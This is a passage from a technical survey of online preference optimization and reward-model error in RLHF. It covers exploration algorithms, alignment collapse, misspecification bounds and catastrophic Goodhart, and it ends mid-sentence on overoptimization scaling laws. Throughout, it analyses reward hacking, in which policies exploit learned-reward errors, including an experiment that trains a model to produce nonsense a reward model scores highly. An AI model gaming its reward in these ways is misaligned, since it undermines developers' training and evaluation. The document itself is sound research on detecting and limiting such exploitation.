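At a given KL divergence, each round's policies had a higher true reward than those of the round before. But the multi-step method achieved about 85% of the hybrid method's improvement over DPO without any new labels. It fits a reward model to the offline data, uses it to label samples from the policy, and lowers β in stages. Much of the improvement may therefore come from training on the policy's own responses, whether the labels come from new comparisons or from a reward model fitted to the offline data.

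In a larger experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, π₂ produced responses by drawing eight samples from π₁ and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. After three rounds, the trained model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 24.2%, higher than with offline DPO. Neither experiment tested the uncertainty rule, because U has no closed form for neural reward models.

### Coverability and optimism in XPO

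Xie and colleagues avoid an explicit uncertainty estimate. Their algorithm, exploratory preference optimization (XPO), optimizes over a class Π of policies, and its guarantee depends on a property of this class called coverability. The coverability coefficient is

C_cov = min_μ max_{π, x, y} π(y | x) / μ(y | x),

where μ ranges over all response distributions and π over the class. The minimum makes this different from the coverage conditions described earlier, which fix μ as the distribution of the data. Here it is enough that some distribution covers every policy in Π, even if nobody knows it or has data from it.

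For a single prompt, the best μ gives each response a probability proportional to the highest probability that any policy in Π gives it. C_cov is the sum of these highest probabilities. If Π contains every policy over the three responses, C_cov is 3, while all-policy coverage by the reference policy is 50. In the one-in-a-million example, if Π contains only the reference policy and the optimal policy at β = 0.05, C_cov is about 2, even though the density ratio between those two policies is about a million.

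In each round XPO compares a response from the current policy with a response ỹ from the reference policy. It then chooses the policy in Π that minimizes

α·Σᵢ log π(ỹᵢ | xᵢ) + DPO loss,

where both terms use all rounds so far. This is nearly the loss of regularized preference optimization, the pessimistic method of Liu, Lu and colleagues, with the sign of the extra term reversed. Their term raises the probability of baseline responses, while XPO's lowers the probability of reference responses.

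The Gibbs formula shows why a lower probability amounts to optimism. Averaging r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z over reference responses gives

β log Z − E_ref[r] = −β·E_ref[log π_r] + a constant.

The left side is the most that any policy could gain over the reference policy on the penalized objective if r were the true reward. So among the rewards that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO favors one under which this gain is large. Either the resulting policy is good, or the next labels show that the gain was overestimated. In the one-in-a-million example, XPO can try the policy that gives the rare response without waiting for the reference policy to produce it.

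Xie and colleagues prove that XPO brings the gap with the KL term below ε after a number of comparisons of order

C_cov·log|Π| / ε²,

up to logarithms and a factor of (V + R_max)²·e^(4R_max), where R_max is the reward range and V/β limits |log(π/π_ref)|. There is no factor of exp(1/β), and β can shrink as data accumulate, so the result extends to the gap without the KL term. The reward range still matters a great deal, since e^(4R_max) is 55 at a range of 1 and about 500 million at a range of 5.

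C_cov can also be very large. If Π contains a thousand policies that each always give a different response, C_cov is 1,000, and an optimistic algorithm can only try them one after another. For language models, the general upper bound is the number of possible responses, and nobody has a useful estimate for a realistic policy class. The optimistic term also makes the loss non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimize as β goes to zero. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched the performance of less exploratory DPO variants with significantly less preference data.

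### When optimism chooses uninformative pairs

Optimism decides which responses look promising, but a comparison also needs a second response. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that a bad choice of the second response can undo the benefit. One of the algorithms they examine is value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO). In each round, VPO draws two responses from the current policy and adds the labeled pair to the data. It then chooses the reward function that maximizes

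log-likelihood + α·max_π {E_π[r] − E_cal[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)},

and the next policy is the Gibbs policy of this reward. The calibration policy π_cal is a fixed baseline that makes the value independent of the arbitrary reward level.

The counterexample has one prompt and three responses. Response a₀ has a true reward of 1, and a₁ and a₂ have a true reward of 0. The reference policy and the initial policy are uniform, while the calibration policy gives a₀ a probability above 1/2. With probability 4/9, the first pair does not include a₀. The data then contain nothing about a₀, so VPO can assign it the lowest allowed reward and assign a₁ or a₂ the highest, r_max, which maximizes the possible gain over the calibration policy. The resulting policy gives a₀ a probability of at most exp(−r_max/β), so the next pair almost certainly compares a₁ and a₂ again.

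VPO thus explores a₁ and a₂ because their rewards relative to a₀ are uncertain, but comparing them with each other does not reduce that uncertainty. Li and Yan prove that when r_max/β ≥ 3, the gap, including the KL term, stays above 1/2 for ½·exp(r_max/β) rounds with probability at least 16%. With r_max = 1, that is about 11,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 240 million at β = 0.05.

XPO avoids this problem by drawing the second response from the reference policy. But if the reference policy nearly always gives a bad response, the comparisons are lopsided. SE-POPO solves this by replacing the policy that supplies the second response. In Li and Yan's example of XPO's kind of sampling, the reference policy almost always gives a response with reward 0, and rarely gives either of two good responses, with rewards r_max and r_max − 2. If the good responses are rare enough, then with probability at least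 1/64 the gap stays above 0.01 for as many as ½·exp(r_max) rounds, or about 11,000 at r_max = 10. This is consistent with XPO's theorem, whose bound grows exponentially in the reward range.

Li and Yan's own remedy is to compare each policy with the one from the previous round, which also becomes the new calibration policy. They bound the regret, which is the sum of the suboptimality gaps over all T rounds, by order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with only polynomial factors in the other parameters. The exponent is 0.505 at β = 0.02 and 0.667 at β = 1. However, the proof covers a single prompt with A unrelated responses, and the bound is polynomial in A, so it is useless for whole responses from a language model.

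### How much the KL penalty explores by itself

A KL-regularized policy is random, so it tries inferior responses even when nothing tells it to explore. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, show how cheap learning can be under such a penalty. Their regret is of order

d·log N·log T / β,

where N is the size of the reward class and d is its eluder dimension, roughly the number of times new data can surprise a model that already fits the old data. Earlier bounds grew like √T. The result implies a sample complexity of order d·log N/(βε). Unlike the two-batch scheme that first reached the 1/ε rate, it needs no coverage by the reference policy.

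This algorithm, KL-UCB, is optimistic because it adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward. Its proof mirrors the one for pessimistic rewards, where the expected squared reward error along the path from π* to π̂ is largest at π*. When the learned reward is never below the true one, this error is instead largest at π̂, the policy that collects the data. The gap is therefore at most E_π̂[(r̂ − r*)²]/(2β), and new samples from π̂ reduce this bound. The theorem covers noisy numerical ratings, but Zhao and colleagues expect it to extend to comparisons.

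Greedy sampling drops the bonus and draws responses from the Gibbs policy for the reward estimate without it. Regret is still logarithmic, because when rewards lie in an interval of width R, the probabilities that two Gibbs policies give any response differ by at most a factor of e^(2R/β). The squared error on the path is therefore at most this factor times the squared error under the current policy. For R = 1, the factor is 7.4 at β = 1, about 500 million at β = 0.1, and 3 × 10⁴³ at β = 0.02. The lower bound for online DPO shows that some exponential factor is unavoidable without deliberate exploration.

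Greedy sampling looks better when measured by regret at temperature zero, which scores only the response with the highest learned reward after each round. This measure leaves out the KL term, and the policy's randomness adds no regret. An example is the three-response problem without C, with learned rewards kept between 0 and 1 and both responses in each pair drawn from the current policy. At β = 0.5, the policy gives both responses often enough that at least 15% of pairs compare A with B. B wins 73% of these comparisons, so the chance that A has won at least half of them falls exponentially with their number. The expected number of rounds in which A ranks first is therefore at most about 61, however long training lasts. This keeps regret at temperature zero bounded, while the regret of the policy's own samples, even without the KL term, grows without limit because the policy never stops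 giving A.

At β = 0.05, the same calculation gives a bound of 3 billion rounds. If the first labels happen to favor A, the policy almost stops giving B, so few later comparisons can correct the mistake. In both analyses, only a strong penalty can replace deliberate exploration.

Coverage also improves between rounds, which the worst-case factor does not reflect. As in the two-batch scheme, a policy trained on a reward estimate accurate to within β covers π* well. In the one-in-a-million example at β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the excellent response 2.2% of the time, about 21,500 times as often as the reference policy. If developers have estimated its reward as 0.9 instead of 1, the current policy gives it 0.8% of the time, and the optimal policy gives it only 2.7 times as often as that. The next batch is thousands of times more informative about this response than the first was. But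 the first batches must find the response and roughly estimate its reward before coverage improves, which takes on the order of a million samples from the reference policy.

The dispute over deliberate exploration is largely about β and the reference policy. Greedy sampling finds good responses if the reference policy gives them reasonably often, but it can miss them almost indefinitely if they are very rare and β is small. Deliberate exploration matters less for exploitability, because an overrated response that the policy comes to favor also appears in the policy's samples, where comparisons with reference responses will expose it.

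### When the reward model cannot represent the truth

New comparisons can expose an error without correcting it. All the guarantees in this section assume that either the reward or the optimal policy is realizable, and that the algorithm fits all the data collected so far and finds the optimum of its objective. Under these assumptions, new labels eliminate wrong candidates until only good ones remain.

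The reward model in the earlier example has one parameter, θ, and a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 1.5 for A, B and C. The model ranks C first when θ is positive and A first when θ is negative, but it never ranks B first. In this example, developers have unlimited comparisons, each between a response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and they refit θ to all of them after every round.

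| At β = 0.05 | θ | A | B | C | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Offline: pairs from the reference policy | 0.77 | <0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.98 |
| Online: where refitting settles | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Gibbs policy for the true reward | – | <0.01 | >0.99 | <0.01 | 1.00 |

Online data help a great deal here. When the policy gives C, labelers reject it and θ falls. But these rejections can change the learned reward only by lowering θ, which also lowers the reward of B relative to A. Training settles where the two effects balance, with C still making up about a quarter of the responses. The gap never closes, so the regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Deliberate exploration would not help, because labelers already compare all three responses as often as developers want.

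### The policy as leader and the reward model as follower

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyzes this feedback between the policy and the reward model as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader because its responses become the reward model's training data, and the reward model follows by fitting those data.

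Let ψ be the policy's parameters and θ the reward model's. The policy's objective J(ψ, θ) is the learned reward minus the KL penalty, and the reward model minimizes a loss L(ψ, θ) on responses from the policy. If θ*(ψ) is the minimizer, a policy that anticipates the refit would maximize F(ψ) = J(ψ, θ*(ψ)). By the chain rule,

dF/dψ = ∂J/∂ψ + (∂J/∂θ)·(dθ*/dψ), where dθ*/dψ = −(∂²L/∂θ²)⁻¹·(∂²L/∂θ∂ψ).

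The term ∂J/∂ψ is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The other term, called the steering term, describes how a change in the policy alters the next reward model. Ordinary training omits it.

Gauthier and colleagues show that following the full gradient is the same as ordinary training on an effective reward. In their simpler version, the reward model learns from numerical ratings with a squared-error loss, and the effective reward is

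r̂(y) − (r̂(y) − r*(y))·gᵀH⁻¹∇r̂(y),

where ∇r̂(y) is the gradient of the learned reward with respect to θ, g is its average over the policy's responses, and H is the second derivative of the loss. If the factor gᵀH⁻¹∇r̂(y) is positive, the correction lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones.

For a linear reward model with a constant term and no regularization, the factor equals 1 for every response, so the effective reward is exactly the true reward, even when the reward model cannot represent it. This happens because a least-squares fit with a constant has an average error of zero on its own training data. After the refit, the policy's responses therefore receive their true reward on average, and a policy trained to anticipate the refit is optimized for that average.

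Gauthier and colleagues derive a similar effective reward for comparisons. The identity is no longer exact, because the constant cancels in reward differences, but anticipation can still help. In the one-feature example, suppose the policy always gave B. After the refit, θ would be 0.96, and the policy's objective would be 0.52 above the reference policy's, compared with only 0.07 where ordinary refitting settles. Ordinary training cannot stay at this better policy, because at θ = 0.96 the learned reward is higher for C than for B. The policy therefore moves toward C, without taking into account that labelers will then reject it.

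The paper calls the resulting failure alignment collapse. The policy moves to responses that the reward model overrates, and the reward model then trains on a narrow set of responses that were selected because of its own errors. Even if this training corrects an error, the policy may have moved to another region where the reward model is wrong.

The gradient formula shows that ordinary training omits something. To show that this omission can do harm, Gauthier and colleagues analyze a linear reward model r̂(y) = ⟨w, y⟩ in a setting where the true reward has a single peak. The penalty is β‖y‖²/2, so the best response is y = w/β. Each reward update adds a multiple of the latest y to w. Since y is a multiple of w, these updates can change the length of w but not its direction. Under conditions on the step size and the other constants, the policy settles beyond the best point on the line through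 the initial w, and it can never leave that line to reach the true peak.

They also simulated a small neural reward model with two hidden layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent samples. With ordinary training, the policy approached the true optimum and then drifted away. Widening the layers to 256 units largely eliminated this drift, as did training the small network on all past samples. Training it on a buffer of 500 samples did not help consistently. The small network could therefore learn enough about the true reward to guide the policy, as long as it kept training on its earlier data.

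Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds an approximate steering term to the reward. The approximation replaces H with the identity matrix and g with the gradient at the given response. For ratings, the correction becomes −(r̂ − r*)·‖∇r̂‖², which lowers the reward of every overrated response. Computing this correction requires the true reward, so they also propose a lookahead version that estimates the error from the latest change in the reward model's predictions. In the simulation, the version with the true reward reached the optimum.

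The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so that there is a unique best fit. This was false in the simulation, where H had a negative eigenvalue at all 81 checkpoints. The approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one computed with H, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96.

### The experiment with Llama-3.2-1B

Gauthier and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 rounds with one prompt each. In each round, the policy wrote eight candidate responses of at most 32 tokens. Ordinary training selected the response with the highest learned reward, while FPO added its correction to that reward before selecting. A frozen copy of the original Llama model wrote a reference response and acted as the labeler, using a true reward based on the probability it assigned to each response. The policy then trained on the selected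 response, and the reward model trained on the comparison between the selected and reference responses.

A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model compared the resulting policies on the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with the true preferences vs. ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Lookahead FPO vs. ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 |
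| FPO with the true preferences vs. lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 |

The large advantage in the first row is weak evidence for the steering theory. That version of FPO consults the labeler about all eight candidates before selecting one, so it selects partly on the true preferences. Ordinary training gets a label only for the response it has already selected. The lookahead version does not have this extra access to the labeler, and its lead is small. A one-sided test gives p = 0.029, which would be about 0.057 in a two-sided test, and each method was trained only once. The evaluation also compares the trained policies only with one another, so it does not show whether ordinary training caused collapse, meaning that the model became worse than it was at the start.

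The setup still shows how realizability, an assumption of the positive theorems, can fail in practice. Only the final layer of the DeBERTa reward model was trainable, so the learned reward was a linear function of fixed features, as in the theory of Xiong and colleagues. Realizability would require the labeler's preferences to be linear in those features too, and nothing in the setup ensures this. If they are not, the learned reward stays wrong however many new comparisons are collected, and the bounds for online GSHF, XPO and KL-UCB do not apply.

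The refit also took only one gradient step on the final layer for every four comparisons and never reused earlier ones, whereas the theorems assume an optimal fit to the whole history. There was no KL penalty, so nothing pulled the policy back toward the original model. Selecting the best of eight responses keeps each round's target within about 1.2 nats of the current policy, but these steps can accumulate over 500 rounds.

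## Reward errors that more data do not remove

Let r_∞ be the reward that maximum likelihood would learn from unlimited comparisons of the kind that developers collect. The error in the learned reward then has two parts:

r̂ − r* = (r̂ − r_∞) + (r_∞ − r*).

The estimation error, r̂ − r_∞, shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, while the persistent error, r_∞ − r*, does not depend on n. A policy's excess has a part from each error, and more comparisons reduce only the part from estimation error.

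Persistent error can come from the reward class. The one-feature reward model in the previous section never ranks B first, whatever the data.

Reward error that more data do not remove can also come from the preference model. Suppose 70% of labelers prefer response D to response E by 1 unit of reward, while the other 30% prefer E by 5. The average reward is 0.8 higher for E. But if each labeler's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, D wins 51.4% of comparisons, so a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled labels ranks D slightly higher.

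Finally, the labelers may be wrong. If they cannot tell that response C in the three-response example is false, they may judge it as if its reward were 1.5. Collecting more of their labels then reinforces the error. Confidence intervals shrink around 1.5, ensemble members converge to it, and online comparisons repeat the same mistake.

### Persistent error in offline and online bounds

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, add persistent error to an offline bound for linear rewards. Let ε_app be the largest difference, at any response, between the true reward and its best approximation in the reward class. With high probability, the suboptimality gap without the KL term is at most

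D + O(Λ·√(d/n)) + 2ε_app,

up to logarithms and the sigmoid factor. Here d is the number of features, Λ measures coverage, and D is the cost of the penalty, at most β times the optimal policy's divergence from π_ref. The last term has a factor of 2 because the gap compares two policies, and the approximation can misjudge each by ε_app.

With 4,096 features, ε_app = 0.05, and the other factors set to 1, the statistical term falls to 0.1 after about 410,000 comparisons. Collecting 100 times as many would lower the sum of the last two terms only from 0.2 to 0.11.

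The bound assumes that the fitted reward approaches the best approximation as data grow. Maximum likelihood instead converges to the reward that best fits the compared pairs. In the one-feature example, the best approximation has θ = −0.67 and, after a constant shift, ε_app = 0.83. But comparisons drawn from the reference policy rarely include C, so the fit converges to θ = 0.77. The full best response then always gives C, and its gap of 2 exceeds 2ε_app = 1.67. Poor coverage can therefore increase the harm from persistent error as well as from estimation error.

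For DPO, Nika and colleagues replace the last term with the smaller of 2ε_app and a multiple of β·KL(π_θ‖π*), where π_θ is the best policy among those whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features. If β shrinks like 1/√n and this divergence stays bounded, the new term goes to zero as n grows, so they conclude that DPO can avoid the persistent loss.

This conclusion depends on the policy class. The identity for the regularized gap implies that β·KL(π_θ‖π*) equals the amount by which π_θ falls short of π* on the penalized objective. In the one-feature example, if policies can adjust the reference probabilities only through that feature, none has a true reward above 0.63. As β goes to zero, the shortfall approaches 0.37 and the divergence grows without limit. DPO therefore avoids this error only if its policy class can represent what the reward class cannot. *Understanding the Performance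 Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) also lists realizability as an assumption of DPO.

In the online setting, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, bound the regret over T rounds, including the KL term, by order

(1/β)·(d·log(NT/δ) + T·ζ²).

Here ζ corresponds to ε_app, N is the size of the reward class, and d is now the eluder dimension of that class. The first term grows only logarithmically with T, but the second can add as much as ζ²/β in every round. For tasks with H steps, this maximum is H³ζ²/β per episode.

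The persistent loss depends on the square of the error, as in the fast-rate bounds. With ζ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the loss per round is about 0.001, compared with 0.02 from a bound of 2ζ. With ζ = 0.1 and β = 0.02, it is 0.5, so the 2ζ bound is better, at 0.2. As with estimation error, the squared dependence does not apply to the true reward or the excess.

The algorithm of Hong and colleagues adds ζ to its exploration bonus, so developers must know ζ or search over candidate values, which takes extra work. The theorem covers noisy numerical ratings, not comparisons. Since ζ is the largest error at any response, one response with a large error makes the bound useless, even if that response is rare.

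### Catastrophic Goodhart

Errors on rare responses can also be so large that a KL budget hardly limits how much the learned reward overstates the true reward. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−ax) for every a > 0. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have arbitrarily high expected learned reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. When the heavy tail comes from error, the true reward of these policies may be no higher than the reference policy's.

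The proof constructs such a policy from a threshold t. If q is the reference probability of a reward above t, the policy raises this probability to a and keeps the relative probabilities within each side of the threshold unchanged. The expected reward rises by roughly a·t or more, while the divergence is about a·log(a/q). With a = c/t, the gain stays at roughly c or more as t grows, but the divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/q). This bound goes to zero because a heavy tail means log(1/q) grows more slowly than t.

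Suppose, for example, that the error follows a power law, exceeding x with probability x⁻³ for every x ≥ 1, and that the true reward is standard normal and independent of the error. The policy raises the probability of errors above t to 1/√t.

| Threshold t | Reference probability | New probability | KL (nats) | Gain in learned reward | Limit for normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 1.06 | 15 | 1.26 |
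| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 1% | 0.22 | 150 | 0.57 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1% | 0.034 | 1,500 | 0.22 |
| 100 million | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.01% | 0.0045 | 15,000 | 0.08 |

The entire gain in learned reward is error, and the true reward does not change. The last column gives σ√(2K), the most that any policy could gain at that divergence if the errors were normal with the same variance. Selecting responses by learned reward instead of error hardly raises the true reward. Responses with a learned reward above 100 have an average true reward only 0.03 above the overall average, because nearly all of them exceed 100 through error.

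With such a tail, E_ref[exp(r̂/β)] is infinite for every β, so the Gibbs policy does not exist and the penalized objective has no maximum. A language model with a length limit can produce only finitely many responses, so its reward is bounded, but Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range.

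The theorem shows that these policies exist, not that training finds them. A run of a few million episodes would probably never sample a response with reference probability 10⁻¹², let alone 10⁻²⁴. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that other policies can do well on the learned reward. With a fixed penalty, they expect that the learned reward and the divergence would more likely grow together, which might still allow the true reward to rise. With a cap on the divergence, they think the true reward would probably end up near its starting level. Once exploitation produces most of the learned reward, further exploitation raises it more than improving quality does for the same increase in divergence.

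### Light tails and independence

Independent error does much less harm when its tail is light enough. The Gibbs policy multiplies each response's probability by

exp(r̂/β) = exp(r*/β)·exp(e/β), up to normalization.

If e is independent of r* under the reference policy and E_ref[exp(e/β)] is finite, the second factor does not affect the distribution of the true reward. That distribution is therefore the same as with a perfect reward model at the same β. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is unbounded, it then rises without limit as β goes to zero. (Their formal statement omits independence, but their discussion says that the result requires it.)

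Some of the divergence still goes toward raising the error instead of the true reward. If the true reward and the error are independent standard normals, a Gibbs policy at 10 nats gains 6.3 in learned reward but only 3.2 in true reward. With a perfect reward model, it would gain 4.5 at the same divergence. As β falls, the gap between learned and true reward grows, but the true reward also rises, so the policy exploits the error without overoptimization.

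The independence assumption is hard to relax. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true reward is standard normal and the error has mean zero at every level of true reward. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Yet among responses with a very high learned reward, the average true reward tends to zero, because a mediocre response with a large error is more common than an excellent one. In the three-response example, the rewards are bounded, so the tails are as light as possible, but the error depends on the true reward because the only overrated response is also the worst. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why reward models with apparently light tails still lead to overoptimization.

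### Tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. The Llama responses matter more because a reference policy does not write random tokens.

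Sampling gives little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, so they also searched for token sequences with high Starling scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found had a score of about 2.2 and a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03 in learned reward. This is far from catastrophic Goodhart, although a stronger search might find worse sequences.

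In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce tokens that an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scores highly, even when the text is nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores grew heavier than that of a normal distribution. As the KL divergence increased, the Skywork score kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. A light tail in the scores of ordinary responses is therefore weak evidence about the scores of the responses a policy will find.

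They propose penalizing the Rényi divergence instead,

D_α(π‖π_ref) = (1/(α − 1))·log Σ_y π(y)^α·π_ref(y)^(1−α), with α > 1.

The Rényi divergence of order α tends to the KL divergence as α goes to 1 and equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2. In the power-law example, the order-2 divergence rises from 9.2 in the first row of the table to 36.8 in the last, while the KL divergence falls. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if the error has standard deviation s, the excess is at most s·√(exp(D₂) − 1), or 0.28 in this example at D₂ = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for every α > 1 when the tail falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some θ > 0. This condition allows tails heavier than exponential but excludes power laws. The bound does not go to zero as the divergence does.

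In the attack experiment, Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4 prevented the decline in the separate score. But all runs used β = 1, and the Rényi divergence increases with its order α, so these penalties were also stronger than the KL penalty. The experiment therefore does not show that they would beat a KL penalty with a well-chosen β.

### Bounded rewards

Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded learned reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but warn that the bound can introduce its own error. If the true reward is heavy-tailed, as with trading profits, clipping removes any incentive to increase gains or reduce losses beyond the bounds.

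Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the learned reward r̂ with σ(r̂ − r_ref), where r_ref is the learned reward of a reference response. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that the policy's response beats the reference, so it lies between 0 and 1. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and used DeepSeek-V3 to judge it against the supervised model on AlpacaEval 2.0. After one epoch, the length-adjusted win rate was 70.8% with the sigmoid and 0.1% with the ordinary reward.

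Bounding the rewards did not by itself explain the improvement. Clipping rewards to within one running standard deviation of the running mean gave a win rate of 0%, while rescaling them by their running minimum and maximum gave 67.0%. Fu and colleagues argue that the sigmoid also helps by stabilizing the critic, the network PPO uses to predict rewards. Consistent with this, they found a smaller benefit with GRPO, which has no critic.

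Part of the effect may be the same as that of a stronger KL penalty. In the three-response example, centering the learned reward on its reference average of 0.41 and applying the sigmoid gives A, B and C rewards of 0.40, 0.64 and 0.75. At β = 0.05, the Gibbs policy then produces C 30% of the time instead of 99.9%, and its expected true reward is 0.40 instead of −1.00. The transformation limits how much an error can raise the learned reward, but because it is monotone, it cannot correct a wrong ranking. C still ranks first, and at β = 0.01 the policy again produces it 99.9% of the time.

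### Low average error and high regret

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average performance on held-out data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret, which here means a small suboptimality gap for the policy trained on that reward. But for any fixed error level, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret, even with policy regularization.

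If every response to a single prompt has probability at least p_min in the data, an average absolute reward error of ε limits the error at any response to ε/p_min, so the full best response has a gap of at most 2ε/p_min. For whole responses from a language model, p_min can be below 10⁻⁴⁶⁹, and no achievable ε makes this bound useful.

Even with a KL penalty, a reward model with a small average error can produce a policy with low true reward. Suppose every response has a true and learned reward of 1, except for one with true reward 0 and reference probability p = 10⁻⁶. At β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy gives that response 99% of the time if its learned reward is 2.84. The expected true reward then falls from 1 to 0.01, although the average absolute error under the reference policy is only 2.8 in a million. At p = 10⁻¹², a learned reward of 4.22 has the same effect, with an average error of about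 4.2 in a trillion. The penalty adds β·log(1/p) to the required error, but the average weights that error by p.

A bound on the reward limits this construction. If no learned reward can exceed 2, then at β = 0.1 a worthless response can dominate the trained policy's output only if the reference policy produces it more than about once in 22,000 samples. An error on such a response could still go undetected, but a large test set would probably include the response.

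Experiments also show that a reward model can be accurate on a dataset but less accurate on the policy's own responses. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on different mixtures of existing responses and responses from the initial policy. The model trained only on existing responses correctly ranked 76.2% of pairs of existing responses, but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy. The model trained only on the policy's responses correctly ranked 63.0% of existing pairs and 66.0% of pairs from the policy. Reward models that were accurate on existing responses but not on the policy's own worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

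### Errors that slow training and errors that help

A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still make training slow if it gives almost the same reward to the responses the initial policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues prove that policy gradient training needs time at least on the order of v^(−1/3) to raise any expected reward by a fixed amount, where v is the variance of the learned reward under the initial policy. An inaccurate reward model with a high variance can therefore raise the true reward much faster than a perfectly accurate one with a low variance.

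They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using another reward model as the true reward and normalizing the scale of all the learned rewards. After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.51 with accuracy on existing responses, and 0.94 with the average of the two. These figures are rough because they come from only six reward models, one of which was built to have high accuracy but low variance. Some learned rewards worked better than the true reward for a while, as the true reward had a lower variance, but this advantage disappeared with longer training.

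Both properties also matter for Gibbs policies. The covariance Cov_ref(r*, r̂) determines their initial gain in true reward, and it equals the correlation between the two rewards times their standard deviations. A flat reward model therefore has a small covariance even if its ranking is perfect. A developer can offset flatness by lowering β, at least when optimization is exact, but no β corrects a wrong ranking.

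Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify errors by their effect on policy gradient training. They analyze a single prompt, exact gradients and no KL penalty. If each response has its own logit θ_y (its unnormalized log-probability), then

dθ_y/dt = π(y)·(r̂(y) − E_π[r̂]).

Only responses with above-average learned rewards gain logit, and likely responses gain it fastest. This leads to the following classification:

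- Harmful errors give a bad response a high learned reward. Even a middling reward can do harm, because the policy may get stuck on that response before it finds a better one.
- Benign errors affect responses whose learned reward stays below the initial average, or responses that the initial policy rarely gives.
- Beneficial errors underrate a mediocre response that is more likely than the best one. The policy then moves directly to the best response instead of stalling on the mediocre one, and the time saved can be arbitrarily long.

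The claim about rare responses depends on training time, so it does not contradict the example of a worthless one-in-a-million response that takes over the Gibbs policy near β = 0.072. Under the equation above, that response would need about a million units of time to take over, whereas a response with the same advantage over a single alternative needs only about 7 units to go from 50% to 90%. Policies from training that stops early can therefore exploit rare errors much less than Gibbs policies do. In a neural network, however, responses share parameters, so a rare response can also become more likely as similar common ones do. The guarantee that Shang and colleagues prove for shared features lasts only for a time proportional to log(1/p).

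They used the classification to adjust ranking accuracy by not counting a wrong ranking when the worse response still scores below the policy's average. Across four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and 13 reward models, the adjusted accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help, although errors on them are benign in the theory.

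## How well the bounds predict measured overoptimization

The theorems in the earlier sections compare the learned reward with a true reward that nobody observes. To test them, experimenters treat a large reward model's score as the true reward. They use this gold reward model to label pairs of responses, train a smaller reward model on the labels, and optimize a policy against the smaller model. Since the gold model can score any response, they can track both rewards as the policy moves away from π_ref.

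*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. The learned reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 90,000 comparisons, which always labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. The study optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy by best-of-N sampling or with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

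This method misses any error that the gold model makes about human preferences. It may also understate the learned model's errors, because Gao and colleagues' gold and learned models all used the GPT-3 architecture, and similar models may make similar mistakes.

### Curves in the square root of the divergence

Let d be the square root of KL(π‖π_ref). Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold reward closely followed

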